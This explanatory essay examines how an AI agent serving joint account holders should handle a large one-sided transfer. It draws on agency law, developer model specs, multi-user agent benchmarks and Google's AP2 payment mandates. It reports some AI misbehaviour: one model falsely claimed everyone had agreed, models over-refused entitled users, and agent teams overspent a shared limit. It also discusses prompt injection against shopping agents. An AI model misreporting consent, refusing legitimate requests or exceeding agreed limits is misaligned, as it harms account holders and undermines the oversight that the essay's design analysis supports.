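Gifts are the most obvious thing that a calculation based only on transactions can miss. In *Shourek v. Stirling* (1993), an elderly woman added her late husband's niece to her accounts. The niece had paid in nothing, and she made withdrawals four hours before the woman died. Based on the transactions alone, the niece had no right to any of the money. But the Indiana Supreme Court sent the case to trial because the woman might have intended a gift. Bank staff had explained the types of ownership to the woman before she chose one, and she had given the niece keys to her home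 and told her where to find the passbooks.

Private agreements are just as hard to identify from bank records. Lee and Yang gave opposite accounts of what they had agreed, and the bank's records were consistent with either. Ana's claim changes by $600 depending on whether she and Ben agreed to divide the $2,400 rent equally or 3:1, but the payment looks the same in the bank's records either way.

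Bank statements don't show who supplied deposited cash or how withdrawn cash was spent. Suppose Ben had handed Ana $1,000 in notes as his contribution and she had deposited it with her own money. The statement would credit her with $9,000, although $1,000 of that was his. With rent split equally, counting the $1,000 as Ben's would raise his net contribution from $1,800 to $2,800. If Ben withdrew $200 in cash and bought Ana's groceries with it, the money shouldn't count against him, but he would need a receipt or her word to prove it.

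Even an electronic deposit can be ambiguous, because the definition covers money that someone else pays in for a holder. A $2,000 transfer from Ben's parents might be for Ben alone or for the couple.

Unpaid work doesn't count as a deposit, but it can affect how a court treats a withdrawal. In *Estate of Jones*, a 2012 Minnesota case, a daughter who cared for her father without pay withdrew money from their joint account while he was alive. After he died, his other children claimed the money for his estate. The court let her keep it, noting her unpaid care and finding no evidence that he meant for anyone else to have the money when he died.

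The purpose of the account may matter more than any of these factors, and the evidence for it can be very slight. In *Warren v. Warren* (2021), a Mississippi court upheld a claim against a woman who had withdrawn $300,000 from joint accounts that another woman had funded. The court relied heavily on the fact that she had repeatedly called them the other woman's accounts.

Net contribution is a running total, so the agent needs a record of every transaction since the account opened. If it has only the past year's transactions, it can't calculate each holder's share of the balance at the start of that year.

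Ana and Ben can fill some of these gaps by writing down how they divide the rent, which deposits are gifts and what the account is for. The notes could also help if a creditor tried to collect from the account. According to Weisbord and Sterk, in most states a creditor of one holder can collect from the whole account unless the other holder proves what he or she put in. If Ben ran up debts, Ana might have to prove her contributions to his creditors even if she and Ben had never disagreed about the money.

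## Choosing between legal authority and shares as the agent's rule

Ben can validly order the $6,000 transfer, but in most US states he would owe Ana part of it afterwards. The household agent could make any payment that the holder who asks has legal authority to order, or it could limit each holder to his or her own share. Before choosing between these rules, whoever sets up the agent has to know whether it works for one holder or both.

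### Whom the agent works for

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as bookkeepers and brokers. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, one of loyalty and trust, in which the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

A computer program can't be a legal agent (Kleinberger, 2011), so a legal agent's duties don't bind the household agent. Those duties might bind a firm that had agreed to run the account for its customers, though most firms would presumably disclaim any such agreement in their terms. Agency law is still a useful guide because it describes what Ana and Ben could expect of a human bookkeeper with the same access.

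If Ben subscribes to an agent alone and Ana never uses it, Ben is its only principal. Section 8.01 of the Restatement requires a legal agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job, and later sections add duties to follow lawful instructions and keep the principal's confidences. Ben's bookkeeper, for example, shouldn't tell Ana what Ben plans to do with the money if she asks.

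*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) deals with AI agents that talk to other people on one principal's behalf. The other person may flatter the agent, pressure it or invent urgency to get something the principal never authorised. An agent for Ben should resist this from Ana without becoming so defensive that it refuses Ben's own cooperative requests, such as to tell her when his part of the rent will arrive.

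Ana and Ben's agent takes instructions from both, so its position is closer to the one covered by section 3.16, which lets two or more people, as co-principals, appoint one agent. A bookkeeper working for both would owe loyalty to each. That causes no difficulty when the rent is due, since both want it paid. Ben's transfer, however, would move money from their shared account to one that only he controls.

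Section 8.06 covers dealings between principals who share an agent. The agent must treat each of them fairly and in good faith, and must tell each one anything that would reasonably affect that person's judgement, unless they already know it or don't want to know. A bookkeeper would therefore have to tell Ana about Ben's order, and telling her after the money was gone would be of little use.

Ana's earlier instructions to the agent also matter. Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act. If Ana said on the first day, "Do whatever either of us asks", her words literally cover the $6,000, but she was probably thinking of bills. An agent that took her words as permission to move more than half the balance to Ben would be guessing at what she meant, when one question during setup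 could have settled it.

### The case for legal authority

An agent that follows legal authority checks only whether the holder could validly order the payment from the bank. Ben could, so the agent sends the $6,000. Banks already work this way, and *Philipp v Barclays Bank* shows that they need to make few inquiries before carrying out a customer's order.

Mrs Philipp, a fraud victim, lost her argument against Barclays. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of the 2023 judgment, *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)*, a bank must carry out its customer's instruction promptly unless they have agreed otherwise, and it is not concerned with whether the payment is wise.

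Mrs Philipp relied on an earlier case, *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, which concerned instructions from a customer's agent, such as a company director who signs for the company. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is trying to defraud the customer, it must make inquiries before it pays. Buddle Findlay's *UKSC rules on the bankers Quincecare duty* explains that the judge, Mr Justice Steyn, based this duty on the bank's implied promise to take reasonable care.

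The Supreme Court gave a narrower explanation, which Maitland Chambers' *The Supreme Court hand down a landmark judgment* describes as ordinary agency law. An agent's authority to give payment instructions doesn't include authority to defraud the customer, so signs of fraud give the bank reason to doubt that the agent has authority for that payment. Mrs Philipp gave the instructions herself, so there was no agent whose authority the bank could doubt.

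Ben is a customer of the bank, so his order looks like Mrs Philipp's. The difference is that the bank also owes the balance to Ana, and Ben can draw on it alone only because she agreed to an either-to-sign mandate. Arguably, her agreement doesn't cover fraud, just as a company's appointment of a director doesn't. The possible exception in the Fielding case, for a bank with reason to suspect that a husband is abusing the mandate, supports this argument. The answer shouldn't change if the household agent sends the order, since the order is still Ben's. If the agent made up the transfer, no customer would have given an instruction.

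Software is also poorly equipped to judge who owns the money, a question that divided the judges in *Lee v. Yang* and *Whitlock* even after full argument. If the agent wrongly refuses a transfer, it keeps Ben from his own money, perhaps on the day his tax bill is due. A refusal may also achieve nothing, because Ben can make the transfer himself in the banking app.

Someone who favours shares can reply that the discharge statutes protect banks, and a firm that runs an AI agent usually isn't one. Ana and Ben also haven't asked the agent to promise, as the bank does, to carry out either holder's orders without question. *Philipp* also gives this view a little support. If an agent's authority never includes defrauding its principal, an agent that works for Ana has no authority from her to help Ben cheat her.

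The banking app is a poor excuse as well. A bookkeeper who thinks a payment is wrong can't justify making it on the ground that the client could have gone to the bank. The app also makes a refusal less of an obstruction. If Ben can send the money himself in two minutes, an agent that declines has cost him two minutes. (It costs far more to someone who relies on the agent because of a disability.)

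### The case for shares

Ben's right to withdraw the money doesn't determine how much of it he may keep. If an agent that works for both of them sends Ben the full $6,000, it may be giving him $4,200 of Ana's money on his word alone. Suing for it might cost her more than she would recover, so stopping the transfer is worth much more to her than a right to claim the money back.

Helping Ben might also be wrongful in itself. Under section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which many US courts follow, a person who knows that someone else is breaching a duty and gives them substantial help can be liable for the harm. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this principle to hold a woman liable for the death of a man killed during a burglary by the burglar she lived with. She had kept the burglar's books but took no part in the burglaries.

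Ordinary service providers are much less likely to be liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the group behind it the same services as everyone else, even if they knew the group used their platforms. A firm that sells a general-purpose agent would probably be in a similar position. A friend who set up an agent for Ben specifically to drain Ana's savings would be much closer to the burglar's bookkeeper. English law also holds people liable for dishonestly assisting a breach of trust, which could matter if Ben holds part of the money on trust for Ana.

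Software can't be liable, so liability would depend on what the people behind it knew. It is unclear whether a court would treat a figure the agent calculated as something its provider knew. If it would, calculating shares carries a risk, because an agent that puts Ben's share at $1,800 and then sends him $6,000 leaves a record of the problem. Developers might then prefer that agents not calculate shares, so that no such record exists.

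The reply in favor of legal authority is that nobody can wrongfully assist a lawful withdrawal, and a court that followed *Mack v. Mack* would treat Ben's withdrawal as lawful. Ana may have told him over dinner that he could have the money. It is also quite normal in a shared household for a holder to withdraw more than his share and pay it back a week later.

A shares rule can also be unfair even when the agent calculates every share correctly. Suppose Ben stayed at home with the couple's children and paid nothing into the account. If he and Ana were unmarried, most US states would presume that none of the balance was his. An agent that enforced shares would also make couples who had pooled their money start tracking who paid in what again.

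### Why an estimate can't be a hard block

Suppose Ben asks for $2,200 instead of $6,000. If he and Ana split the rent equally, his share is $1,800, which is $400 less than he is asking for. If they split it 3:1, his share is $2,400, which covers the request. An agent that blocked every request above a holder's estimated share would therefore approve or refuse this one depending on how it assumed the rent was split.

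The agent would have to make assumptions about more than the rent. With the rent split equally, cash that Ben gave Ana to deposit could raise his share to $2,800, and equal ownership of the account would raise it to $4,800. Only the lowest of these four estimates would justify refusing him.

The $6,000 exceeds all four estimates, so the agent can tell that the request is unusually large without knowing which estimate is right. That is enough reason to stop and ask, but not to refuse, because Ana may have agreed to the transfer, and no estimate of shares can show whether she did.

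### Agreeing limits or asking each time

Ana and Ben could avoid the argument about shares by giving the agent a rule in advance. They might let either of them use the agent for rent, bills and groceries, and let each move up to $500 a month to a personal account. For anything larger, they would have to go to the bank themselves. The agent wouldn't need to calculate anyone's share, and it would have clear instructions from both principals.

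They would also have to agree on who can change the rule. If either could lift the $500 limit alone, Ben could do so just before asking for $6,000. If every change needed both holders' consent, Ben could stop Ana from lowering a limit that now worried her. A sensible compromise is to let either holder lower the limit but require both to raise it. Even then, neither holder alone should be able to cut off payments for rent and groceries.

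An agreement like this has weaknesses that better drafting cannot fix. People tend to make it while they are getting on well, and it may no longer suit them after a separation or job loss. One person may also have dictated the terms to the other.

Alternatively, the agent could make ordinary payments at either holder's request, but ask the other holder before sending a large amount to one of them. It would pay the $2,400 rent, because that covers a home they share, but would need Ana's approval to send $2,400 to Ben's own account. It would have to add up transfers over time, or Ben could get his $6,000 in twelve payments of $500. Ben could also have the money sent to his brother, so the agent would need to question large payments to unfamiliar people as well.

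Whom a confirmation step protects depends on who confirms. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the company's release notes, announced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November for some US subscribers. Before the agent buys anything, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. This would protect Ben if his agent chose the wrong hotel. But if the same kind of approval applied when Ben asked the agent to transfer money to himself, he would be confirming his own request, which would not protect Ana.

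### Five payments

The table applies each rule to five payments, using the $500 limit from the example above. In the last row, Ana is Ben's elderly mother. She supplied all the money, added Ben to the account only so he can pay her bills, and limited the agent to her own expenses.

| Request | Legal authority | Shares | Agreed limits | Asking the other holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben buys $180 of groceries | Pays | Pays while he has a share left | Pays | Pays |
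| Ben moves $6,000 to himself | Sends it all | Sends no more than his share | Sends no more than $500 | Asks Ana |
| Ben moves all $9,600 to himself the night before he leaves Ana | Sends it all | Sends no more than his share | Sends no more than $500 | Asks Ana |
| Ana moves $3,000 to herself so that she can leave Ben, who abuses her | Sends it all | Sends it all, since she paid in enough | Sends no more than $500 | Asks Ben |
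| Ben moves $2,000 from his mother's account to himself | Sends it all | Refuses | Refuses | Asks his mother |

A strict shares rule can give the wrong result even for groceries. If nobody pays in for two months, two more rent payments reduce the balance to $4,800. With the rent split equally, Ben's share falls to minus $600 and Ana's to $5,400. The agent would then refuse to let Ben buy food for both of them, even though Ana might be happy for him to do so.

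Legal authority works worst when a couple separates. Whoever asks first gets the whole balance, so a holder who fears the other will empty the account has a reason to empty it first. The $500 limit prevents this, at least through the agent. A shares rule is less predictable, because it might give Ben anything from $1,800 to $4,800.

Asking the other holder protects Ana when Ben tries to empty the account, but it could put her in danger when she is the one leaving. If the agent asked Ben to approve $3,000, he would learn that she is preparing to go. Evidence on economic abuse suggests this risk is serious. A shares rule happens to help Ana here because she has paid in $9,000, but the agent would refuse her under that rule if Ben had kept her from working and she had paid in nothing. Only a legal authority rule lets her take the money regardless of who earned it and without alerting Ben.

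The agent can't solve this by treating the two departures differently, because in both, a holder secretly moves money out of a shared account shortly before leaving, and an abuser can easily claim to be the victim. But the agent can tell whoever is asking that it must contact the other holder about a transfer above the limit, and offer to drop the request. Ana could then use the banking app, or go to the bank, without alerting Ben. For this to work, the agent must also keep the dropped request out of any history Ben can see.

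Not telling Ana about Ben's request fits poorly with the agent's duty to tell each co-principal what matters to them. The agent probably has less to disclose if it has sent no money, but a human bookkeeper in the same position might well disagree. Ben could also drop his request when the agent warned him and take the $9,600 through the app himself. The agent would then not have helped him, but it wouldn't have protected Ana either.

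If the agent follows legal authority, Ben can take money from the convenience account even though his mother gave him access only so that he could help her. The agent could ask her first, which works if she understands the question, but some people who need help with their bills will approve whatever their child asks them to. Written limits from when she set up the account are more reliable. She could also name someone else, perhaps another of her children, to check larger payments. If the agent followed shares instead, it would have to consider who benefits from each payment. Otherwise it would stop Ben from buying her prescriptions, because he has no share in the account.

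Legal authority therefore makes sense as an outer limit. The agent should never send more than a holder could order, but it shouldn't carry out every order within that limit. If it works for both Ana and Ben and they haven't agreed on another rule, it shouldn't send the $6,000 on Ben's instruction alone. It should tell him that it needs Ana's approval for a transfer this large to one of them, and ask whether he wants it to contact her. If the agent works only for Ben, it can send the money unless it has good reason to believe that he is wrongfully taking what belongs to Ana.

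### What the developers' own rules say

If Ana and Ben have agreed nothing, the outcome may depend on the rules that AI developers publish for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. The Spec's own fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the developer who builds the product, instructions from the end user, and flexible defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that this ranking resolves conflicts among OpenAI, developers and users. All end users are on one level, so neither Ana nor Ben outranks the other.

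Within a level, a later message supersedes an earlier one it contradicts. This works well when one person changes his mind, but it can go badly wrong with two people. If Ana tells the agent on Monday never to send Ben more than $500, and Ben asks for $6,000 on Tuesday, a literal reading of the rule lets Ben's request override Ana's limit because it came later.

A developer can prevent this by putting the couple's agreed limits in its instructions, which outrank anything either partner types later. The *Model Spec* also requires an agent to work within an agreed scope, which covers how much it may spend and when it must stop for approval. Only the original user or developer can approve a change to that scope. When the user's goals are unclear, the agent should keep irreversible costs low. An agent following these rules would have good reason to ask before sending $6,000.

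OpenAI's rules give less support to an agent that defends Ana's share on its own initiative, because they bar models from acting as enforcers of law or morality. If both holders have told the agent to apply a limit, though, it is only following instructions. The rules also bar a model from contacting someone on its own initiative to resolve a user's problem with that person. An agent that works for Ben alone therefore shouldn't warn Ana, but an agent can message her if both holders have told it to seek confirmation.

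These passages come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the document on 18 August 2026. The main changes it lists concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what a model can do.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* leaves more to the model's judgement. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and end users. Claude should generally put ethical conduct ahead of helpfulness, so the harm to Ana could count against Ben's request even if no instruction mentioned her. But this ranking doesn't settle whether Claude should believe Ben when he says Ana has agreed. Anthropic accepts that clear rules work better than judgement when errors are very costly or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Large transfers from a joint account seem to meet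 both conditions.

### How well models handle several users

Even if the rule is clear, a model may not follow it when two people want different things. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. They describe the agent's task as choosing the action *a* that gives the highest weighted total of what each user gets from it:

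w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + …

Here U is the value of the action to a user and w is the weight the agent gives that user. Hard rules first exclude some actions, such as serving a junior employee at the expense of a senior one who wants the opposite.

Under the formula, equal treatment doesn't settle Ben's request. If the agent gives Ana and Ben the same weight and counts only dollars, Ben gains $4,200 of the transfer at Ana's expense, so the total is the same whether or not the agent pays. Yang and colleagues avoid such ties in their test of conflicting instructions by giving the simulated users authority levels from 1 to 10.

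*Harness-MU* (2026), a proposed control system for agents with several users, also gives each user a level in an organisational hierarchy. Two holders of an either-to-sign account would be on the same level. The system's user profiles are fixed, whereas a court order can suddenly change a holder's authority.

In one of the tests by Yang and colleagues, a chief executive orders a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it, and the model has to select the valid instructions and carry them out. Nearly all the models did worse when instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, fell from 86% to 62%. GLM-5.3, which had the best average across all the tests, lost only three percentage points.

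An agent enforcing shares can be too strict as well as too lenient, and another test measured both errors in models guarding confidential information. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping information from people who weren't entitled to it, but only 60.4 for helping those who were. A payment agent with the same tendency would protect Ana's money very well but often refuse Ben his own. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, but its score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. With a similar payment agent, Ben might get more than his share by asking repeatedly.

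The hardest test was arranging a meeting, which resembles getting a second holder's approval. The model had to ask each person when they were free and choose a time that suited everyone required to attend. GLM-5.3 did best on this test, succeeding in 80.1% of cases. Llama-3-70B, an older model, once said that everyone agreed although a participant had explicitly said otherwise. A payment agent that made this mistake would send the $6,000 after Ana had said no.

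None of these tests involved a joint account. The users were simulated employees, and the interfaces gave the models both people's messages as if they came from a single user, with labels showing who wrote each one. An agent designed to keep Ana's and Ben's messages apart might do better.

Yang and colleagues argue that outside a benchmark, authority should come from explicit rules on "ownership, delegation, consent", and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. They also recommend authorisation checks outside the model, although their own trials of written policies and request filters gave mixed results. For a joint account, such a check is fairly simple, because the payment system can reject any transfer above an agreed amount to an account holder. A $500 limit would apply no matter how often Ben asks, even if the model wrongly concludes that Ana agreed to more.

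## Setting payment limits in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Software outside the model can enforce a spending limit only if the limit is written in a form the software can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides such a form for purchases. The user approves a digital mandate, which is a cryptographically signed record of what an AI agent may buy or pay, and the companies involved check it before taking the money.

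AP2 wouldn't cover Ben's transfer of $6,000 to his own account, because the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* ties every payment to a merchant's checkout, and the transfer involves no merchant. But Ana and Ben's agent may also shop with a card on the joint account, and it can empty the account that way too.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. The first version mainly covered purchases that the user approves at the checkout. Guides from that year describe an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, names that the current version doesn't use. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, lets an agent buy things while the user is away. It was still the documented version in late August.

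Google has also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The group announced the donation on 28 April 2026 (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). Nawrocki points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (2026) that the donation also helps Google keep its influence over agent payments.

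A FIDO Alliance working group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases by agents. The group is starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's format for proving what a user approved. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on authentication and delegated authority for agents. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, warns that without coordination, different protocols will represent consent and constraints differently. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 as a foundation for members to evaluate and develop further, so the fields and limits below could change.

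### Five roles and two kinds of mandate

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company may fill several of them. The Shopping Agent finds the goods and fills the basket. The Merchant sells the goods, and the Merchant Payment Processor takes the payment for the merchant. The Credential Provider, such as a digital wallet, manages the user's payment details and releases a token for a particular purchase. The Trusted Surface is the screen where the user reads and approves what the agent proposes.

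A language model normally runs the Shopping Agent but is not allowed to run the Trusted Surface. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text an agent reads, such as a product description, contains instructions meant to hijack it. They therefore treat the agent as a possible attacker. Deterministic code must carry out every check, even at a company that uses a language model for other parts of its role.

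A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay and with what, and goes to the Credential Provider, the merchant's processor and sometimes the card network. The card network therefore doesn't need to see what is in the basket. Each mandate has an open form, which states limits for later purchases, and a closed form, which approves one specific purchase.

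### Who signs

Suppose Ana wants a washing machine and keeps her phone at hand while the agent shops. AP2 calls this the human-present flow.

1. The agent fills the basket, and the merchant signs the final checkout, with the price and the goods.
2. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered it.
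3. Ana reads the details on the Trusted Surface and approves them, for example with her fingerprint. The Trusted Surface then signs both mandates with her key.
4. The Credential Provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token.
5. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against the basket and starts the payment. Its processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The merchant and its processor each return a signed receipt.

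In the human-not-present flow, Ana might tell the agent to buy the machine once it costs less than $600. Before leaving for work, she signs an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. These contain the agent's public key and her constraints, which are machine-checkable limits such as the maximum price. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates with its own private key. The companies receive the open and closed mandates together and check that Ana approved the limits and that the purchase stays within them. A thief who copied the open mandate couldn't use it without the agent's private key.

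Each receipt records success or an error and contains the hash of the closed mandate it answers. The agent needs this information because a purchase that seems to have failed may still go through. Until it has a receipt rejecting the first attempt, it may not present the same open mandate again. (Taken literally, this would also prevent a monthly order. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, read AP2 as allowing reuse where the user's recurrence and budget limits permit it.)

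The receipts go to the agent, the merchant's side, the Credential Provider and sometimes the network. Nobody has to send one to the other account holder. If Ben has his own agent, Ana may first learn of a purchase it makes from the bank statement.

### The limits in a Payment Mandate

A closed Payment Mandate must identify its type and version, the checkout, the payee, the amount and the payment instrument, such as a card. It may also include a payment date, creation and expiry times, signs of fraud risk that the Trusted Surface collected, and the firm that starts a payment from a bank account. An open mandate can fix any of these in advance and add the following constraints.

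| Constraint | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of a single payment | Nothing above $500 |
| Budget | The total of all payments under one open mandate | $6,000 for a new kitchen |
| Agent recurrence | How often, and how many times, the agent may use the open mandate | Once a month, 12 times |
| Allowed payees | The merchants it may pay | Two named supermarkets |
| Allowed payment instruments | The cards or accounts it may use | Only the joint account's debit card |
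| Allowed payment initiation providers | The firms that may start a bank payment | One named open banking firm |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest payment dates | Only in April |
| Reference | The open Checkout Mandate the payment must belong to | Only the kitchen order |

The open Checkout Mandate has two constraints of its own, one on the merchants and one on the exact goods. If the list of goods requires one pair of shoes in red or blue and one pair of socks, a basket with only the shoes fails, and so does one with both the red and the blue pairs of shoes.

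Some ordinary household rules are awkward to express. Ana and Ben might want the agent to spend up to $500 a month, in any number of purchases. But a budget doesn't renew each month, and a monthly recurrence allows only one payment a month. They would have to sign a new $500 mandate every month or settle for a single monthly purchase of up to $500.

Developers also need to check the units. A closed Payment Mandate gives its amount in cents, so $6,000 appears as 600000. The documentation also defines the amount range in cents, although one of its examples is 100.50. It gives no unit for the budget, only an example of 1000.00. If Ben's app writes a $6,000 budget as 600000 and the verifier reads it as dollars, his budget becomes $600,000.

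### One user and no payer

AP2's *Glossary* defines "User" as "The human initiating the task and providing financial authority." It defines "Payer" separately as a person or entity that holds a payment account, but lists "User" and "Holder" as related terms. On an account with one holder, all three words usually describe the same person. On Ana and Ben's account, Ben can be the user for a purchase while both are holders.

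The closed Payment Mandate has a field for the payee but none for the payer. It identifies the card or account, which may be enough to tell whether Ana or Ben is paying if their cards have different numbers. If they registered their joint account instead, the mandate's fields don't show which of them is paying.

The signature may not show whose mandate it is either. AP2 has two models for signing on the user's behalf. In the first, Ben has a credential from an issuer that the companies trust, and his mandates are signed with his own key. If Ana has a separate credential, the companies can tell her mandates from his.

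In the second model, the company that provides the agent shows Ben the mandate in its app, gets his consent and signs the mandate with its own key. If Ana uses the same app, the company signs for her with the same key. A sample mandate of this kind in the documentation names the company but no person. AP2 allows extra claims, so the company could add one naming the holder, but it isn't required to. Without that claim, the Credential Provider would have to ask the company who approved the purchase.

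None of the constraints requires a second person's approval or refers to a holder's share. Ana and Ben can partly make up for the lack of a share-based constraint by agreeing on the amount of Ben's share and setting it as the budget in his mandate. If they can't agree, a share-based constraint wouldn't help either, because the software would have no figure to check against.

### Two $6,000 budgets on one account

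Suppose Ana signs an open Payment Mandate with a $6,000 budget for furniture, and Ben signs one with a $6,000 budget for a motorbike and equipment. Both mandates allow the agent to make several payments with the joint account's debit card. The account holds $9,600.

For each new payment, the verifier applies this test:

amount requested + total already spent under this mandate ≤ budget

The agent buys $5,000 of furniture for Ana, as her mandate allows, leaving $4,600 in the account. The agent then tries to buy a $5,500 motorbike for Ben. The purchase passes the budget test because Ben has spent nothing under his mandate, but it costs $900 more than the account holds. The bank may decline the payment. If it allows the overdraft, both holders owe the bank $900.

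A cheaper motorbike could cause a worse surprise. A $4,000 purchase passes the budget test and the account can cover it, but it leaves only $600, so the next $2,400 rent payment fails.

Together, the two mandates authorise $12,000 of spending from $9,600. AP2's double-spending rules don't prevent this, because they concern repeated use of the same open mandate and these are two valid mandates. One person can create the same problem by signing two mandates, but he knows about both, whereas Ana may not know that Ben has signed one.

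To keep the household's spending within a common limit, the verifier would need a different test:

amount requested + total spent under Ana's mandate + total spent under Ben's mandate ≤ common limit

AP2 has no field for the common limit or for linking one holder's mandate to the other's, but it does more than some other protocols. In *AIP* (2026), which covers delegation between agents, a budget caps what an agent may spend on a task, but the surrounding software has to add up the spending because the verifier doesn't.

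There is good reason to put the common limit in code that can refuse a payment, since showing an agent the account balance before each purchase may not be enough. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) reports an experiment in which a team of three AI agents had to complete a task with 20 command runs between them. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times its allowance. When Heng showed the agents a live count, the team still exceeded the limit in four trials out of five. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st run, every trial stopped at 20. The experiment had only five trials per condition, and the agents were spending commands rather than money.

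### Reserving money before a purchase

Heng describes two remedies, splitting the limit in advance or having one system enforce it. Ana and Ben could split the limit with AP2 as it stands. If they set aside $2,400 for next month's rent, $7,200 is left, and each could sign a mandate with a $3,600 budget. Together the two budgets can't exceed the limit, but Ben can't use what Ana leaves unspent unless they sign new mandates. AP2 also doesn't stop Ben from signing another mandate on his own.

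The other remedy is to keep a single ledger for the account and reserve money before each purchase. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, describes such a reservation as part of a wider system for checking authority to pay. For this account, the reservation would work as follows.

| Event | Available to the agent |
|---|---|
| The ledger starts with the balance less next month's rent | $7,200 |
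| Ana's agent asks for $5,000, and the ledger reserves it | $2,200 |
| Ben's agent asks for $5,500, and the ledger refuses | $2,200 |
| Ana's furniture costs only $4,900, and the ledger releases $100 | $2,300 |

The ledger has to check the available amount and reserve the money in one indivisible step. If it checked both requests before reserving money for either, it could approve both against the same $7,200.

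Suppose the connection fails just after Ana's agent sends the order, leaving the outcome of the payment unknown. If the ledger releases her $5,000 after ten minutes, Ben's agent may spend money that the furniture shop is about to collect. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) instead requires the reservation to stay in place until the system determines the outcome, however long that takes. If nobody can ever determine it, the system permanently writes off that part of the budget. This is safe but could be very annoying for a household, which would have to check the bank statement and correct the ledger by hand.

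A Credential Provider could keep the ledger if every agent purchase went through it. If Ana and Ben use wallets from different providers, only the bank sees all the spending. A ledger outside the bank also can't stop Ben from withdrawing cash, so the $7,200 may be gone when the agent needs it.

### An illustration of second-holder approval

Developers can define new constraints in AP2. Each one needs a unique type, a schema that sets out its fields, and an evaluation algorithm that a verifier uses to check whether the constraint passes. The constraint below is an illustration that isn't part of AP2, and it would go in an open Payment Mandate that Ben signs.

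**Type.** `org.example.second_holder_approval`. AP2 recommends starting the name with a web domain that its author controls, to avoid clashes.

All three schema fields besides the type are required. None is selectively disclosable, so the agent can't hide any of them from a verifier.

```json
{
  "type": "org.example.second_holder_approval",
  "currency": "USD",
  "limit_without_approval": 50000,
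  "approver_key": "Ana's public key"
}
```

The limit is in cents, so this one is $500.

**Evaluation algorithm.**

1. If the payment isn't in the stated currency, fail.
2. Add the payment to everything the agent has already spent under this mandate without Ana's approval. If the total is $500 or less, pass.
3. Otherwise, look for an approval signed with Ana's key for the same checkout, payee, amount and payment instrument. If there is a valid one, pass.
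4. In all other cases, fail.

With this constraint, the agent could buy Ben $180 of groceries twice without asking Ana. A third purchase would bring the total to $540, so it would need her approval, as would the $5,500 motorbike. Because her approval includes the hash of the checkout, the agent couldn't reuse it for something else. The Credential Provider would have to confirm in advance that the key belongs to Ana. Otherwise, Ben could list a second key of his own.

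A company that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. This is the safe choice, but it means that until the companies involved adopted the new constraint, Ben's agent couldn't buy even groceries while he was away.

The same rule also lets Ben buy the motorbike without Ana's approval. When a company can't resolve a constraint, it may bring the user back to approve the purchase directly, and in AP2 the user is Ben. He would then sign the closed mandates himself, with no open mandate and therefore no constraints to check. Ben could also sign a new open mandate that omits the constraint.

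Requiring the second holder's approval in this way would therefore restrain the agent while Ben is away, but not Ben himself. To protect Ana from Ben, the Credential Provider or the bank would have to attach the rule to the account and apply it to every purchase, including those Ben approves in person.

### What the security studies found

A valid mandate can cause harm if it is used to pay twice. This can happen without theft, because an agent that gets no reply may try again. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, studied the problem at eBay before version 0.2 came out. They compared two verifiers in a simulation. The first checked signatures and expiry dates, as they understood AP2 to require. The second also accepted each mandate only once and checked that it matched the agent, the task and the merchant.

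The first verifier caught none of the misuse that Lan and colleagues tested, while the second caught all of it. The second took an average of about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, which shows that the extra checks take little time. The researchers built both verifiers and chose the tests, so the results are weak evidence of how often real payments would go wrong.

Version 0.2 added defences against this kind of reuse, but it makes the Shopping Agent's own deterministic code mostly responsible for avoiding overlapping purchases. Credential Providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. That is a surprisingly weak rule for a protocol that treats the agent as a possible attacker. Anyone choosing a wallet for a joint account should ask whether it rejects overlapping mandates.

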